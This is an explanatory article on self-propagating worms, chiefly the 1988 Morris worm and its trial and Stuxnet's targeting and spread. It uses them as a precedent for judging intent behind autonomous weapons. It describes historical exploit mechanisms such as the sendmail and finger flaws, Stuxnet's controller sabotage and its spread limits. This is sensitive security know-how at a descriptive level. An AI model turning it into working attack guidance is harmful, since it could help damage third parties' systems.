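# Self-propagating malware as a precedent for weapons that act beyond their operators' intent

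## Authorship, intent and self-spreading code

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a person starting each copy. Some worms only spread, but others carry code that erases data or damages machinery, and governments have accused one another of using them as weapons. An organisation that finds a worm on its network needs to know who was responsible, whether they meant to target it, and whether the answers change what it is allowed to do in response.

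Who launched a worm, and why, makes almost no difference to the technicians, who disconnect the infected machines, wipe them and restore what they can from backups. Those questions start to matter a few days later. A prosecutor needs a defendant and, for most serious charges, proof of the defendant's state of mind. An insurer needs to know whether the damage came from a crime or an act of war. A government considering sanctions or force needs to know whether another state attacked it or the worm spread to it from an attack on someone else.

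The same question comes up when a missile or drone that finds its own targets hits something its operators did not choose. Worms have left much more public evidence for outsiders to study than these strikes, few of which have any usable public record.

### How a worm works

A worm enters its first machine through what specialists call the initial infection vector, such as an email attachment, a USB drive or a tampered software update. A person usually has to decide where to place the first copy.

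The worm's copy on the first machine then searches for others within reach and enters them through a software flaw, a stolen password or a shared folder. Each new copy does the same. If every copy infects two more machines an hour, one infected computer becomes three after an hour, nine after two, and about 59,000 after ten, as long as there are still vulnerable machines to find. Real outbreaks are less regular, but they spread too quickly for anyone to approve the victims one at a time.

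Some worms also contain a target check, which runs the payload only if the machine meets a condition, such as a certain make of industrial controller, a date or a keyboard language. The payload is the part of the program that does the damage, for example by encrypting files or changing the speed of a motor.

A target check normally restricts only the payload, so a worm can infect thousands of computers and damage very few. Stuxnet, for example, turned up in several countries and broke centrifuges at one Iranian plant. An author who also wants to confine the spread has to write separate limits. Spreading also does harm of its own. Fast worms of the early 2000s disrupted rail signalling and airline check-in by overloading computers and network links, although nobody seems to have designed them to do so.

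Once a worm starts copying itself, the operator (the person, group or state that launched it) no longer chooses which machines it infects. Each copy follows its instructions on whatever machines it can reach, which may include a contractor's laptop or computers at a foreign branch office that the operator had never heard of. The copies are difficult to recall. A copy on a network with no internet connection cannot receive an order, and a connected copy can receive one only if the author built a channel for it and defenders have not blocked that channel. Other copies remain in backups or on switched-off computers that may be used again later.

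After releasing a self-spreading program, the operator controls it only through limits written in beforehand, such as an expiry date, a cap on the number of copies, a list of permitted networks or a target check. Those limits are only as good as the operator's knowledge of outside networks. Undark's *Forget Killer Robots* reports that Kenneth Anderson, a law professor at American University, has argued that cyber weapons are cheap to make or acquire and that their ability to copy themselves can produce uncontrollable situations. "Uncontrollable" fits some worms better than others, since a strict target check can limit the damage even when copies have spread widely.

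### Who launched it, and what they meant

Authorship concerns who built or launched the code, and intent concerns which effects those people wanted, which they foresaw and accepted, and which they did not foresee. Investigators can establish one without establishing the other. Several governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry, a worm that demanded ransom payments, but its purpose is still unclear. With NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread worldwide, the harder question is how much of the damage abroad the attackers expected.

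A worm can have more than one author. The people who launch it may have taken its most effective component from someone else, who may have built that component for a quite different purpose.

Intent needs an object. "Did they mean it?" has no answer until somebody specifies which effect, on whom. Suppose an intelligence service wants to stop the cranes at an enemy's naval dockyard. It writes a worm that disables a certain make of crane controller and gets it inside on a technician's laptop. The cranes stop. So do the cranes at a grain terminal in a neutral country, which uses the same controllers. Damage of this kind, outside the intended target, is spillover, whether or not the operators saw it coming. The service plainly meant to attack the dockyard. Its state of mind about the terminal could be any of five:

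- *Purpose.* The service wanted the terminal to stop too. Perhaps a second victim would make the attack look like ordinary crime.
- *Knowledge.* Nobody at the service cared about grain. But the planners knew that a maintenance firm carried the same laptops from the dockyard to the terminal every week, and they were practically certain that the worm would travel with them. They launched it anyway.
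- *Recklessness.* An engineer warned in a memo that the worm might well escape to civilian ports. The commander read the memo, had no good reason to run that risk, and gave the order. Recklessness means going ahead while aware of a serious and unjustified risk of harm.
- *Negligence.* There was no memo, because nobody thought about the laptops. A competent team would have.
- *Accident.* The team did think about them, and tied the payload to the serial numbers of the dockyard's own controllers. Unknown to anyone at the service, the dockyard had just sold its old controllers second-hand, and the terminal had bought them. No reasonable amount of care would have turned that up.

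The first four levels follow the grades of fault in the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Many US states have drawn on it. An accident falls below all four levels and normally carries no criminal blame.

The terminal's managers are badly placed to tell these cases apart. The code on their cranes could be identical in every case from purpose down to negligence. The evidence that distinguishes those cases, such as a conversation, a travel schedule or a memo, is in the files of a foreign intelligence service. Only the accident has to leave a trace in the program, and an investigator who finds a list of serial numbers there still has to work out whose they are.

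The levels are also less distinct than they look in the list. Knowledge gradually becomes recklessness as the planners' estimate of the odds of escape falls. Within one service, an engineer may have been sure the worm would escape while the commander who launched it had heard nothing about this. Whether the organisation "knew" then depends on whose knowledge counts, which is more a legal question than a technical one.

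### Automation and autonomy

An automated system runs fixed rules unattended, while an autonomous one chooses among targets or means. The dockyard worm is automated if its author wrote every step, including which addresses to scan, which flaw to try and which make of controller to disable. It would be autonomous if the service had given a program the goal of stopping the cranes and left it to work out which computers to break into, and how. Nobody supervises either program while it runs, but the operators leave more undecided when they launch the autonomous one. This matters for judging intent because an investigator can read a fixed rule and infer something about what its author expected, but a choice the system made after launch may not appear anywhere in what the author wrote.

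Experts disagree about when malware counts as autonomous. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military robotics, told Undark that cyber systems "have been autonomous since the first computer worm copied itself". In the same article, Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory described much existing malware as quite autonomous but not quite intelligent. Kerstin Vignard of the UN's disarmament research institute sets a higher bar in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), writing that machine learning is what will separate merely automated weapons from those with significant autonomy in their decisions. She also points out that network defences already respond to threats faster than a human can observe, and leaves open when such a response stops being automated and becomes autonomous.

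Vignard's usage is better than Scharre's for working out what an operator meant, because it is based on what has replaced a person rather than on the person's absence. In her usage, most worms so far have been automated, including some that spread around the world.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. This definition is close to the one in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense's directive on developing and using such systems. The directive's definition includes weapons that a human supervisor can override, provided they can act without further input. A semi-autonomous weapon should engage only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but an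 operator who tells a weapon to attack any tank of a certain model has left the selection to the weapon.

Government experts working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, have drawn a similar line. Their agreed text of September 2026 covers one or more weapons that together can identify, select and engage a target with force, without human intervention, as the Greek outlet InfoCom reported in *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Just before the group adopted it, the chair recorded two understandings, which appear in an automatic, unofficial United Nations transcript. The first is that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. The second is that the definition still covers a weapon that chooses for itself which objects to hit within a class of targets. The experts had provisionally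 agreed in a working draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, that a human setting the target's parameters does not by itself exclude a weapon from the definition.

None of this requires artificial intelligence. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that sensors and a predefined description of the target are enough, and that the person who activates the weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. So a weapon can be autonomous in the official sense and still run only on fixed rules. This use of "autonomous" is awkward, but it also makes worms comparable. A worm instructed to disable every controller of a certain make does to computers roughly what the chair described.

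The law, though, still treats self-spreading code and autonomous weapons separately. The Department of Defense excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" from its directive. It had also left cyber systems out of the 2012 version. Vignard reports that people familiar with the drafting described that decision as pragmatic rather than principled, because addressing the special problems of cyber operations would have delayed a policy on robots that the department urgently needed. The Geneva text comes from talks under a conventional weapons treaty and is not binding. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* quoted the director of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, who complained that states had "substantially diluted" the text in the last hours. In November 2026 the treaty's members gave themselves two years to develop an instrument, without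 a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

The U.S. Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. No one can tell from the wreckage alone whether an engagement was unintended, because that depends on what the commander intended. The definition also doesn't determine who is to blame. In the dockyard example, the grain terminal was an unintended target whether the commander ignored the engineer's memo or took every sensible precaution.

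The department's directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, not as "never engaging targets". The department therefore openly accepts some failures. A commander might field a weapon knowing that a small share of its attacks will go wrong, without knowing which ones. Any single bad strike then looks like an accident, even though somebody foresaw and accepted that some would occur over the campaign. Whether that was reckless depends on how large the risk was and what justified it.

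### Why worms serve as a precedent

Worms are weapons, or at least tools that people have used as weapons, and they have attacked targets that no person selected individually. Their operators set the conditions, released the code, and in some cases hit companies and hospitals with no evident connection to the conflict. The public has been able to investigate these cases for years, partly because a worm leaves copies of itself on its victims' machines, which private researchers can analyze without any government's permission. Prosecutors and courts have examined some of the same evidence, and the central question in the earliest such case to reach a jury was what a graduate student had meant his program to do.

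## The Morris worm of 1988 and its author's trial

Robert Tappan Morris was in the first year of a computer science doctorate at Cornell when he released a worm onto the Internet on 2 November 1988. The Internet then linked about 60,000 computers, many of them at universities, government laboratories and military sites. Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* calls the worm the first major network-wide attack on computer systems. Programmers took the code apart within days, and some published what they thought its author had been trying to do. A jury convicted Morris in 1990, and the appeal court described his aims in its opinion. Analysts' readings of the code can therefore be compared with a later account of what Morris intended, which is rare with worms.

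### What the worm did

According to the federal appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Morris* (2d Cir. 1991), Morris wanted to show how weak network security was by exploiting flaws he had found. He meant the worm to spread widely, use little computing time and go unnoticed. He released it from a machine at MIT to hide that it came from Cornell.

The worm ran only on Sun 3 and VAX computers using Berkeley versions of the Unix operating system. It exploited a debugging feature in the mail program sendmail that let a stranger send commands instead of a message. It could also make finger, a program for looking up other users, run foreign code by sending it more text than it had room for. The worm guessed passwords, starting with the user's own name and then trying a built-in list of 432 words, and it used lists of "trusted" machines that could connect without a password.

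The worm had no destructive payload. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an analysis by two members of the MIT team that took the worm apart, reports that it did not destroy data or try to, left nothing behind to activate later, and almost never gained administrator privileges. Eugene Spafford of Purdue University found that it sent nothing out of infected machines except copies of itself. It did harm by infecting the same machines repeatedly. As copies accumulated, the machines slowed down until some could do no other work and some failed altogether.

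### Why one time in seven was too often

According to the Second Circuit, Morris wanted to keep the worm off computers that already had it, because he knew that several copies would slow a machine, eventually crash it, and make the worm easier to spot. He therefore had the worm check each computer for an existing copy. But he worried that other programmers would protect their machines by making them falsely report one, so he programmed the worm to install itself anyway one time in seven. He also relied on people shutting down their computers every week or two, which would clear any copies that had built up.

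Whether this works depends on how often a machine faces a new attempt. If there is one attempt a day, the machine gains one surplus copy a week, and the next shutdown removes it. If there is one a minute, the machine gains about 206 surplus copies from 1,440 attempts each day, and a weekly shutdown is too infrequent to prevent the buildup. According to the court, Morris underestimated the number of attempts.

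The worm itself also pushed that number up. Suppose fifteen linked machines have a copy each, and one more copy settles on one of them. It tries the other fourteen, and because one copy in seven ignores the check and stays, it leaves two more on average. Those two have no record of which machines already have the worm, so each tries fourteen others and leaves two more. The newest batch doubles every round, and after ten rounds it contains 1,024 copies, or about 68 per machine. If each copy could reach only three other machines, the surplus would die out, because the break-even point is seven. Making the exception rarer, say one time in a hundred, would only have raised the break-even point to a hundred reachable machines.

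The actual program was worse than the court's description. The court describes a worm that checked a computer before copying itself there, but both code analyses found that a new copy was already running on the machine when it looked for others. A copy that found another and lost the random draw between them quit only after it had gathered lists of machines and users to attack and tried the obvious passwords.

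The check also had bugs. If several copies arrived within a few seconds, most of them escaped all later checks. On an overloaded machine the exchange between copies could time out, so the check was most likely to fail where the worm had already done the most harm. The share of copies that stayed must therefore have been higher than one in seven.

### What the analysts inferred, and how well it held up

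Spafford revised *The Internet Worm Program* (1988) in early December, when Morris was the worm's alleged author but had not publicly confessed. Spafford concluded that whoever wrote the worm had deliberately designed it to infect as many machines as possible and to be hard to track and stop. He also called it "benign in intent", provided only one version existed. An attacker could have released a harmless version widely and a destructive one to a few chosen targets. Spafford thought this highly unlikely, but nobody had systematically compared copies from different sites.

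He thought the overloading meant that the author either did not understand how the program would spread or did not care. He argued that the mechanisms for limiting growth pointed to "a lack of understanding rather than indifference". Eichin and Rochlis similarly thought that the worm spread much faster than its author expected, and that people noticed it for that reason.

The court's account supports much of Spafford's analysis. Spafford guessed that the one-in-seven rule was meant to defeat fake copies planted by defenders, and the court gave the same reason. He thought the text inside the program was scrambled deliberately to obstruct analysis, and the court found that Morris had made the worm hard to detect and read. Both Spafford and the court treated the speed of the spread as a miscalculation.

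The limits on growth that Morris wrote into the worm are good evidence that he got its growth rate wrong. He wrote them before he had a prosecution to answer, so they are better evidence than anything he could have said afterwards, when he had every reason to say he had miscalculated. They are much weaker evidence that he cared about the machines' owners, because someone with no such concern would also have limited the number of copies to keep the worm hidden, and the court reports that Morris wanted it hidden. Spafford noticed that the delay before surplus copies quit helped the worm spread, and that its author seemed not overly concerned about having several on one machine.

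Other inferences were less accurate. Spafford thought it likely that the author had developed the code over a long period, but the court says that Morris began in October 1988, at most about a month before the release. Spafford also suspected that nobody had tested the program, except perhaps its separate parts. Eichin and Rochlis report that Cornell's mail logs show tests of the sendmail attack from 19 October. The code gave no evidence of motive. People suggested revenge, curiosity and a wish to impress someone, but Spafford called these theories speculation.

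The purpose of some features of the program was unclear. When the worm guessed an administrator's password, it made no special use of the extra privileges. Someone suggested to Spafford that this restraint was deliberate. He thought it more likely that the author hadn't considered using them, but accepted that nobody could be sure without knowing the author's motives. Another routine tried to send a single byte to a computer at Berkeley and failed because of a programming error. Spafford suspected a trick to direct blame at people there, while Eichin and Rochlis had no explanation.

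### The warning that came too late

Morris soon saw that the worm was copying itself much faster than he had planned. He had built no way to send it commands, so he could not shut it down remotely. He contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm and prevent reinfection.

Eichin and Rochlis traced the message, which Andy Sudduth had posted from Harvard to a mailing list for network specialists at 3:34 on the morning of 3 November, about ten hours after the worm's release. It recommended three fixes, including one for the flaw in the finger program, which, as far as Eichin and Rochlis knew, nobody else had yet found. The MIT team did not work out that the worm was using finger until about six that evening.

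The message would have been useful, but it was delayed at a mail relay. The court blames a clogged network. Eichin and Rochlis think the relay was probably offline for most of the crisis, and they report that many sites had shut down their mail because the worm was arriving through it. They say the relay held the message for 20 hours, but the timestamps they reprint show a delay of nearly 47. The message reached their mail server at MIT on Saturday morning, after most sites had removed the worm.

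The warning is fair evidence that Morris wanted the damage to stop once he saw it, but weaker evidence of how much risk he had been willing to take when he released the worm. Sudduth later said he had posted the warning anonymously because he "didn't want to answer questions about how I knew".

### How many machines, and at what cost

The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers is based on almost no evidence. On the evening of 3 November, MIT staff told a television crew that the Internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected perhaps 10% of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis call the 10% "a pure guess". Reporters applied it to the whole Internet, and some then wrote that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

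GAO (1989), a report by the investigative office of the US Congress, found that nobody had officially counted the infected machines, partly because no organisation was responsible for doing so. It also noted that other sites did not have MIT's share of vulnerable machines. Ohio State, for instance, escaped entirely, according to Spafford, because the worm could not run on the machines it found there. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the Internet estimated that 1,000 to 3,000 machines were infected. That estimate is hard to reconcile with a message from Stanford, which claimed that the worm had reached most of the roughly 2,500 Unix machines on campus. If so, Stanford alone had more than 1,000 infected machines.

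The cost estimates are worse. The same Harvard researcher put total losses between $100,000 and $10 million. Even the lower figure looks too low, since the GAO report lists losses of $72,500 and $100,000 estimated by NASA's Ames Research Center and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for their own sites. The court's figures for individual sites ranged from $200 to "more than $53,000". Most of the loss was staff time, which each site could count as it liked. The conviction required only $1,000 of total loss, so it did not depend on an accurate estimate.

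### United States v. Morris

Prosecutors charged Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The GAO had warned in June 1989 that the Act was untested on self-spreading programs and left some of its terms undefined. The provision they used covered anyone who "intentionally accesses a Federal interest computer without authorization" and by doing so damages information or prevents authorised use, causing a loss of $1,000 or more. "Federal interest" computers included US government computers and some others. The jury found Morris guilty, and the trial judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

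Morris's appeal depended mainly on which parts of the statute the word "intentionally" applied to. He had clearly meant the worm to enter other people's computers, but he argued that the government also had to prove he meant to stop people from using them. The government replied that the comma after "authorization" separated the adverb from the second half of the sentence. The Second Circuit found the comma inconclusive because courts had applied similar adverbs across punctuation before, so it examined the provision's legislative history.

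The 1984 version of the law used "knowingly" twice, once for the access and once for the damage. In 1986 Congress changed the word to "intentionally" and applied it only to the access. A Senate report on the change said Congress wanted to protect people who accessed someone else's files by mistake, a concern about access rather than damage.

Morris argued that other parts of the Act stated a mental requirement twice only because each half of the offence had a different one. The court found this plausible for those parts but not for his own provision, whose 1984 predecessor had used the same word in both halves. He also quoted the Senate report, which described the new offence as aimed at people who "intentionally alter, damage, or destroy" data, and a House report that called it "malicious damage". These passages are the best evidence on his side, but the court set them aside as isolated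 language. It held that the government had to prove intent to gain unauthorised access, but not intent to cause damage.

Morris also argued that he had merely exceeded his authority, since he had legitimate accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court rejected this too, because he had used the mail and finger programs to break in and had built the worm to reach computers where he had no account.

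One objection to the ruling is that it punished Morris for a result he did not foresee. He conceded that he had trespassed in government computers, which was a misdemeanour. The damage made it a felony, although by the court's account he had designed the worm not to interfere with normal use. A student with the same aims who had calculated the worm's spread more accurately might have faced only the lesser charge. At a U.S. Sentencing Commission (2000) symposium, one speaker made a similar point about teenage hackers, who can cause "enormous unintended loss" with no more malice than a boy throwing rocks at an abandoned factory.

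The objection is weaker than it sounds in this case, because Morris knew that surplus copies could crash a computer. He limited them for that reason, then added an exception so that victims could not use the limit to block the worm. He foresaw this kind of harm but misjudged how much the worm would cause. On the levels of intent described earlier, the break-ins were purposeful. The overloading was negligent or reckless, depending on how seriously he had taken the risk, and the jury did not have to decide which.

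Later defendants made the same argument. The law professor Orin Kerr, in a 2003 *New York University Law Review* article, cites *United States v. Sablan* (1996), in which another federal appeal court, the Ninth Circuit, rejected it under an amended version of the Act. The Act now separates three offences that the 1986 wording combined: causing damage on purpose, causing it recklessly after an intentional break-in, and breaking in and causing damage and loss, with no proof needed of any state of mind about the damage. The third is normally a misdemeanour for a first offender.

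## Stuxnet: finding its target and explaining its spread

Nobody has stood trial for Stuxnet, and no government has officially admitted launching it. Outsiders have had to infer its operators' aims mostly from the code and from where copies turned up, whereas a court set out what Morris wanted from his worm. VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, reported Stuxnet in June 2010. Stuxnet ran on ordinary Windows computers, but it also contained code for reprogramming industrial controllers, the small computers that run motors and valves in factories. Within months, the evidence pointed to Iran's uranium enrichment programme as the target. Analysts still disagree about whether the operators meant the worm to spread so far beyond it.

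### Which machines the worm would damage

The first clue to Stuxnet's target was the location of the computers it infected. When an infected computer had an internet connection, Stuxnet reported the infection to two servers, and in July 2010 the American antivirus company Symantec began monitoring that traffic. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011), in *W32 Stuxnet Dossier*, counted about 100,000 infected computers by the end of September, roughly 60% of them in Iran. Reports of new infections in Iran stopped on 22 August, probably because the country had blocked connections to the servers, so the true Iranian share may have been higher.

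A cluster of infections suggests where a worm started, but it is weaker evidence of what the worm is for. The payload was more informative. Engineers program Siemens controllers from a Windows computer running a package called Step 7. Stuxnet replaced the file that carries instructions between the two, so it could change a controller's program and then hide the changes from anyone who read the program back. In the versions that spread in 2009 and 2010, the main attack went ahead only after a target check with several parts:

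1. The controller had to be a particular Siemens model, the S7-315-2, with a particular communications module.
2. The installation had to include at least 33 frequency converters from either of two makers, Vacon in Finland and Fararo Paya in Tehran.
3. The converters had to run at between 807 and 1,210 hertz, and the worm watched them for about 13 days before it acted.

The first part excluded little, because the controllers were "quite popular models", as Liam O Murchu, one of the Symantec analysts, told Computerworld in 2010. Frequency converters, which set the speed of electric motors, are also common, for instance in water systems and gas pipelines. But a check for converters from a Tehran manufacturer would have made little sense for a target outside Iran, and the speeds fitted the plant at Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges. *Limiting viral spread*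 (Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano, 2021) gives the known operating range of those centrifuges as 807 to 1,210 hertz.

After the 13 days, the worm raised the speed to 1,410 hertz for about 15 minutes and then let normal operation resume. About 27 days later, it slowed the motors to 2 hertz and brought them back up to 1,064 hertz. It kept alternating the two attacks, and during each one it fed the plant's monitoring system normal readings it had recorded earlier. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, explains that the aim was to damage the centrifuges' rotors by spinning them too fast and taking them through speeds at which they resonate.

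### Six groups of 164

The worm contained a second attack routine, for a larger Siemens controller called the S7-417. In the copies that Falliere and colleagues studied, this routine lacked a piece of code and could not run. It was written for six groups of 164 devices, each split into 15 clusters of different sizes. The researchers suggested that the groups might be centrifuge cascades, in which pipes carry the gas from one stage of centrifuges to the next as it becomes more enriched.

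According to Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, Iran built each cascade from 164 centrifuges in 15 stages until 2012, and at Natanz one S7-417 controlled the valves and pressure sensors of up to six cascades. The worm's layout matches this design even in its details. Uranium gas entered Iran's cascades at the tenth stage, and the tenth cluster in the worm's layout is the largest, with 24 devices, and the only one the attack leaves alone, an arrangement there is no reason to expect in a gas pipeline.

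Langner also worked out what the second routine was for. Iran's IR-1 centrifuges, an old design, broke so often that Natanz had valves to isolate a failing machine while the others kept running. If several machines in one stage shut down, the gas pressure there rose, and an exhaust valve released it. The attack took over the controller that ran this system and tried to raise the pressure until it damaged the rotors. In 2007 somebody had uploaded a version with this payload to VirusTotal, a website that scans files for malware, but no antivirus company understood it at the time. The routine that looked unfinished in 2010 was therefore probably left over from an earlier attack, a possibility Falliere and colleagues had raised.

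The Symantec analysts counted the infections, described how Stuxnet checked for its target and reconstructed how it spread. Langner says he was the one who identified Iran's nuclear programme as the target, and that "nobody wanted to believe" it for months.

Some early guesses about Stuxnet's target were wrong. In 2010 attention focused on Iran's nuclear power programme, partly because Iranian officials acknowledged, as Computerworld reported, that computers at a power plant in the south-west were infected. But a power reactor has no centrifuge cascades for the worm to attack. In February 2011 the summary of Symantec's analysis still suggested "a gas pipeline or power plant", although the same edition described the six groups of 164.

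*Stuxnet* (2014), by the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, was more cautious than Langner about the site. It said centrifuges were the most likely target but that their location was not certain, and it named Fordow, another Iranian enrichment plant, as an alternative. This caution has some basis, since the worm checked for particular equipment and would have attacked any plant that had it in the same arrangement. Langner's evidence about the control system at Natanz still makes Natanz much more likely to have been the target.

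### What the inspection reports add

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, monitored Natanz, and their 2009 reports show problems there. These problems are consistent with a successful attack, but Langner warns that they could have had a completely different cause. No outsider has published how many controllers the worm reached.

The worm's effect is hard to measure because IR-1 centrifuges failed constantly anyway. Iran accepted the failures because it could build the machines faster than they crashed. An official photograph from 2008 shows a control-room screen with two centrifuges out of action. To measure the worm's effect, an analyst would need to know the normal failure rate and when the worm entered the plant.

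Symantec's earliest sample dates from 22 June 2009, and that version waited about 13 days before attacking, so it cannot explain anything that broke before July 2009, though the version from 2007 could. Iranian officials denied in 2010 that the worm had damaged any facilities, while Zetter, in *Countdown to Zero Day* (2014), treats the sabotage at Natanz as established. The evidence that Stuxnet was meant for Natanz is very strong. The worm probably broke centrifuges there, but the number is unknown.

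### The record inside each copy

Whenever Stuxnet infected a computer, it logged the time and the names of the computer and its network inside itself. Each new copy also contained the entries from the copy before it, so a copy found in Germany could list every computer on its route, back to the first.

Other antivirus firms sent Symantec the copies they had caught, according to Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines*. Falliere and colleagues collected 3,280 distinct samples, which contained logs of about 12,000 infections. These infections all traced back to ten initial ones at five organisations with a presence in Iran. The ten initial infections involved fewer than ten machines because one computer was a starting point in both 2009 and 2010.

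Symantec did not name the five organisations, but Kaspersky did in 2014, after analysing more than 2,000 copies of Stuxnet. Four of them, Foolad Technic, Behpajooh, Neda and Control-Gostar Jahed, worked in industrial automation. The fifth had a network called Kala. Kaspersky thought the network most likely belonged to Kalaye Electric, a developer of Iran's centrifuges, but could not exclude another company with a similar name.

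| Version built | First infections | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2009 | Foolad Technic, Behpajooh, Neda and Control-Gostar Jahed, 23 June to 7 July 2009 | Few known infections, but also few surviving copies |
| 1 March 2010 | Behpajooh, 23 March 2010 | 69% of the 12,000 infections |
| 14 April 2010 | Foolad Technic, Kala (three computers) and Behpajooh, 26 April to 13 May 2010 | Fewer infections than the March version |

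Targeting contractors makes sense as a way into a plant with no internet connection. In *More on Stuxnet*, Schneier quotes Langner's explanation that contractors had weaker security than Natanz and would eventually carry their laptops and USB sticks inside.

It is less certain how the worm entered the contractors' own computers. O Murchu said the original method was infected USB drives. Kaspersky thought this almost impossible for the first known victim, Foolad Technic, because the worm reached it about 12 hours after it was compiled. But that interval depends on two computers' clocks and time zones, and Symantec warned that any of the times could be wrong. Falliere and colleagues think one USB drive infected all three computers at Kala. Two of those infections are 17 seconds apart in the logs, so either the person moved the drive quickly or the clocks were out of sync.

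The reconstruction also has gaps. Dark Reading traces all of the more than 100,000 infections to the ten starting points, but the logs cover only about an eighth of them. Falliere and colleagues thought a fourth version probably existed, because they had found one of its components without the rest.

### Did it escape from the plant?

In 2012 unnamed American officials reportedly told journalists that a programming error had let the worm escape from Natanz on an engineer's laptop. If the worldwide outbreak began that way, the infection logs in copies found abroad should include a computer at the plant. *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (Grooten, 2014) reports that O Murchu instead concluded from the logs that all the infections originated outside Natanz. Langner also considers the escape story a misconception, according to Help Net Security's *Researcher offers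 new perspective on Stuxnet-wielding sabotage program*.

Starting points outside the plant do not rule out an escape from Natanz, because the worm could have entered from a contractor and left on somebody else's laptop. The route of the largest outbreak, which Kaspersky followed through the logs, is better evidence of how the worm spread. The March 2010 version entered Behpajooh on 23 March. On 24 April it crossed to a network called MSCCO, most likely that of Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker. Mobarakeh has links to dozens of other Iranian enterprises, and within two or three months the worm had reached thousands of computers. By July this chain of infections included companies in Russia and Belarus.

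The main outbreak went through a steelmaker, so the worm didn't have to escape from the enrichment plant to cause it. A smaller branch could still have passed through Natanz, since the logs contain about 1,800 different network names and a name from the plant might not be easy to recognize. Nobody seems to have published a log that shows such a branch.

According to a later press account summarised by Kaminska and colleagues, the operators first recruited an insider, who visited Natanz several times and brought the worm in on a USB drive. They infected the contractors only afterwards, and Kaminska and colleagues attribute the worm's worldwide spread to this change. An early version could spread only when someone opened an infected configuration file in Siemens software. The operators later added the ability to spread through ordinary Windows computers, which suggests that they had lost their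 direct route into the plant, or that it no longer led to the right machines.

### Was the spread a mistake?

A programming error could still have caused the outbreak, even if the worm did not escape from Natanz. Kaspersky blames "certain errors or design flaws" and writes that the attackers lost control, but does not identify any faulty code.

The last two versions of Stuxnet are evidence against a simple bug as the cause of its spread. They were almost identical, and the operators released both at Behpajooh, but the March version spread around the world while the April version hardly spread from there. An error in their shared code should have affected both. Falliere and colleagues suggest that the March version may have reached a department with looser security, or that the surviving samples give a distorted picture. The April version also reached Behpajooh seven weeks later, so it had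 less time to spread before antivirus companies started to detect it. Any of these would explain the difference without a programming error.

The code included limits on its spread. The worm deleted itself from a USB drive after infecting three computers, and it stopped copying itself to new drives after 21 days. It would not install itself on any computer whose clock showed a date after 24 June 2012. O Murchu told Computerworld that "the attackers did not want Stuxnet to spread very far". Like Morris's limits, though, these could reflect a wish for secrecy as easily as concern for bystanders.

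These limits were also weak. The cap of three applied to each drive separately, so new infections could still triple at each step if every infected computer passed the worm to one new drive. The cap did not apply to copies that travelled over a network. The 21-day window also failed to contain the outbreak, since the worm crossed from Behpajooh to the steelmaker after 32 days. The expiry date left the March version more than two years to spread. Falliere and colleagues describe no rule that confined copying to Iran or to a list of networks.

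The April version postponed the date at which the worm stopped copying itself to USB drives, so somebody had reconsidered that limit and loosened it. They did so ten days before the worm reached the steelmaker, so they may not have known how far the March version would spread. But the operators released the worm again on 11 and 13 May, more than two weeks after it had reached the steelmaker. By then their servers could have been receiving reports with the name and network of each newly infected computer that had an internet connection. No public evidence shows whether anyone was reading those reports, but if someone was, the May releases are difficult to call accidental.

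Roel Schouwenberg, then an antivirus researcher at Kaspersky, thought the operators had knowingly accepted a wider spread. He guessed that the 2009 version had failed to reach its target, so the operators built a more aggressive one and "took a gamble". O Murchu agreed that this was possible but told Computerworld that the code contained no clear clues.

Symantec's later comparison of the versions supports part of the theory. The 2009 version used a Windows feature that starts programs from a USB drive, along with a fake "Open" command in the drive's menu. The March 2010 version made infection much easier by exploiting an unpatched flaw that ran the worm as soon as somebody viewed the drive's contents. But the comparison is evidence against Schouwenberg's view that the operators had given up on stealth, because the same update added a driver with a stolen digital signature that hid the worm's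 files on USB drives.

This also weakens Langner's more speculative idea that the attackers may have stopped caring about detection because they saw the campaign as a field experiment with a new kind of weapon. Help Net Security reports his argument that discovery would have shown the world what a superpower could do with such weapons. Discovery may have had that effect, but if the attackers wanted it, they had no need to improve the worm's concealment three months beforehand.

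Kaminska and colleagues conclude that the spread outside Natanz was "highly likely to have been unintentional", because the worm withheld its payload there. But the target check shows only that the operators did not want to wreck other people's machinery, not that they expected the worm to stay away from it. An operator who expected copies to reach hundreds of factories would have needed a strict check more than one who expected them to stay in a single building.

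Falliere and colleagues call the extra infections unintentional side effects, but also write that the attackers may have considered them necessary for reaching the target. These statements are compatible if "unintentional" means unwanted rather than unforeseen, which is the most convincing reading of the evidence. The operators gave a self-copying program to contractors with many customers, and they must have expected it to reach some of those customers, since that was how it would get into the plant. It is much less clear whether they expected it to reach Russia or infect 100,000 computers.

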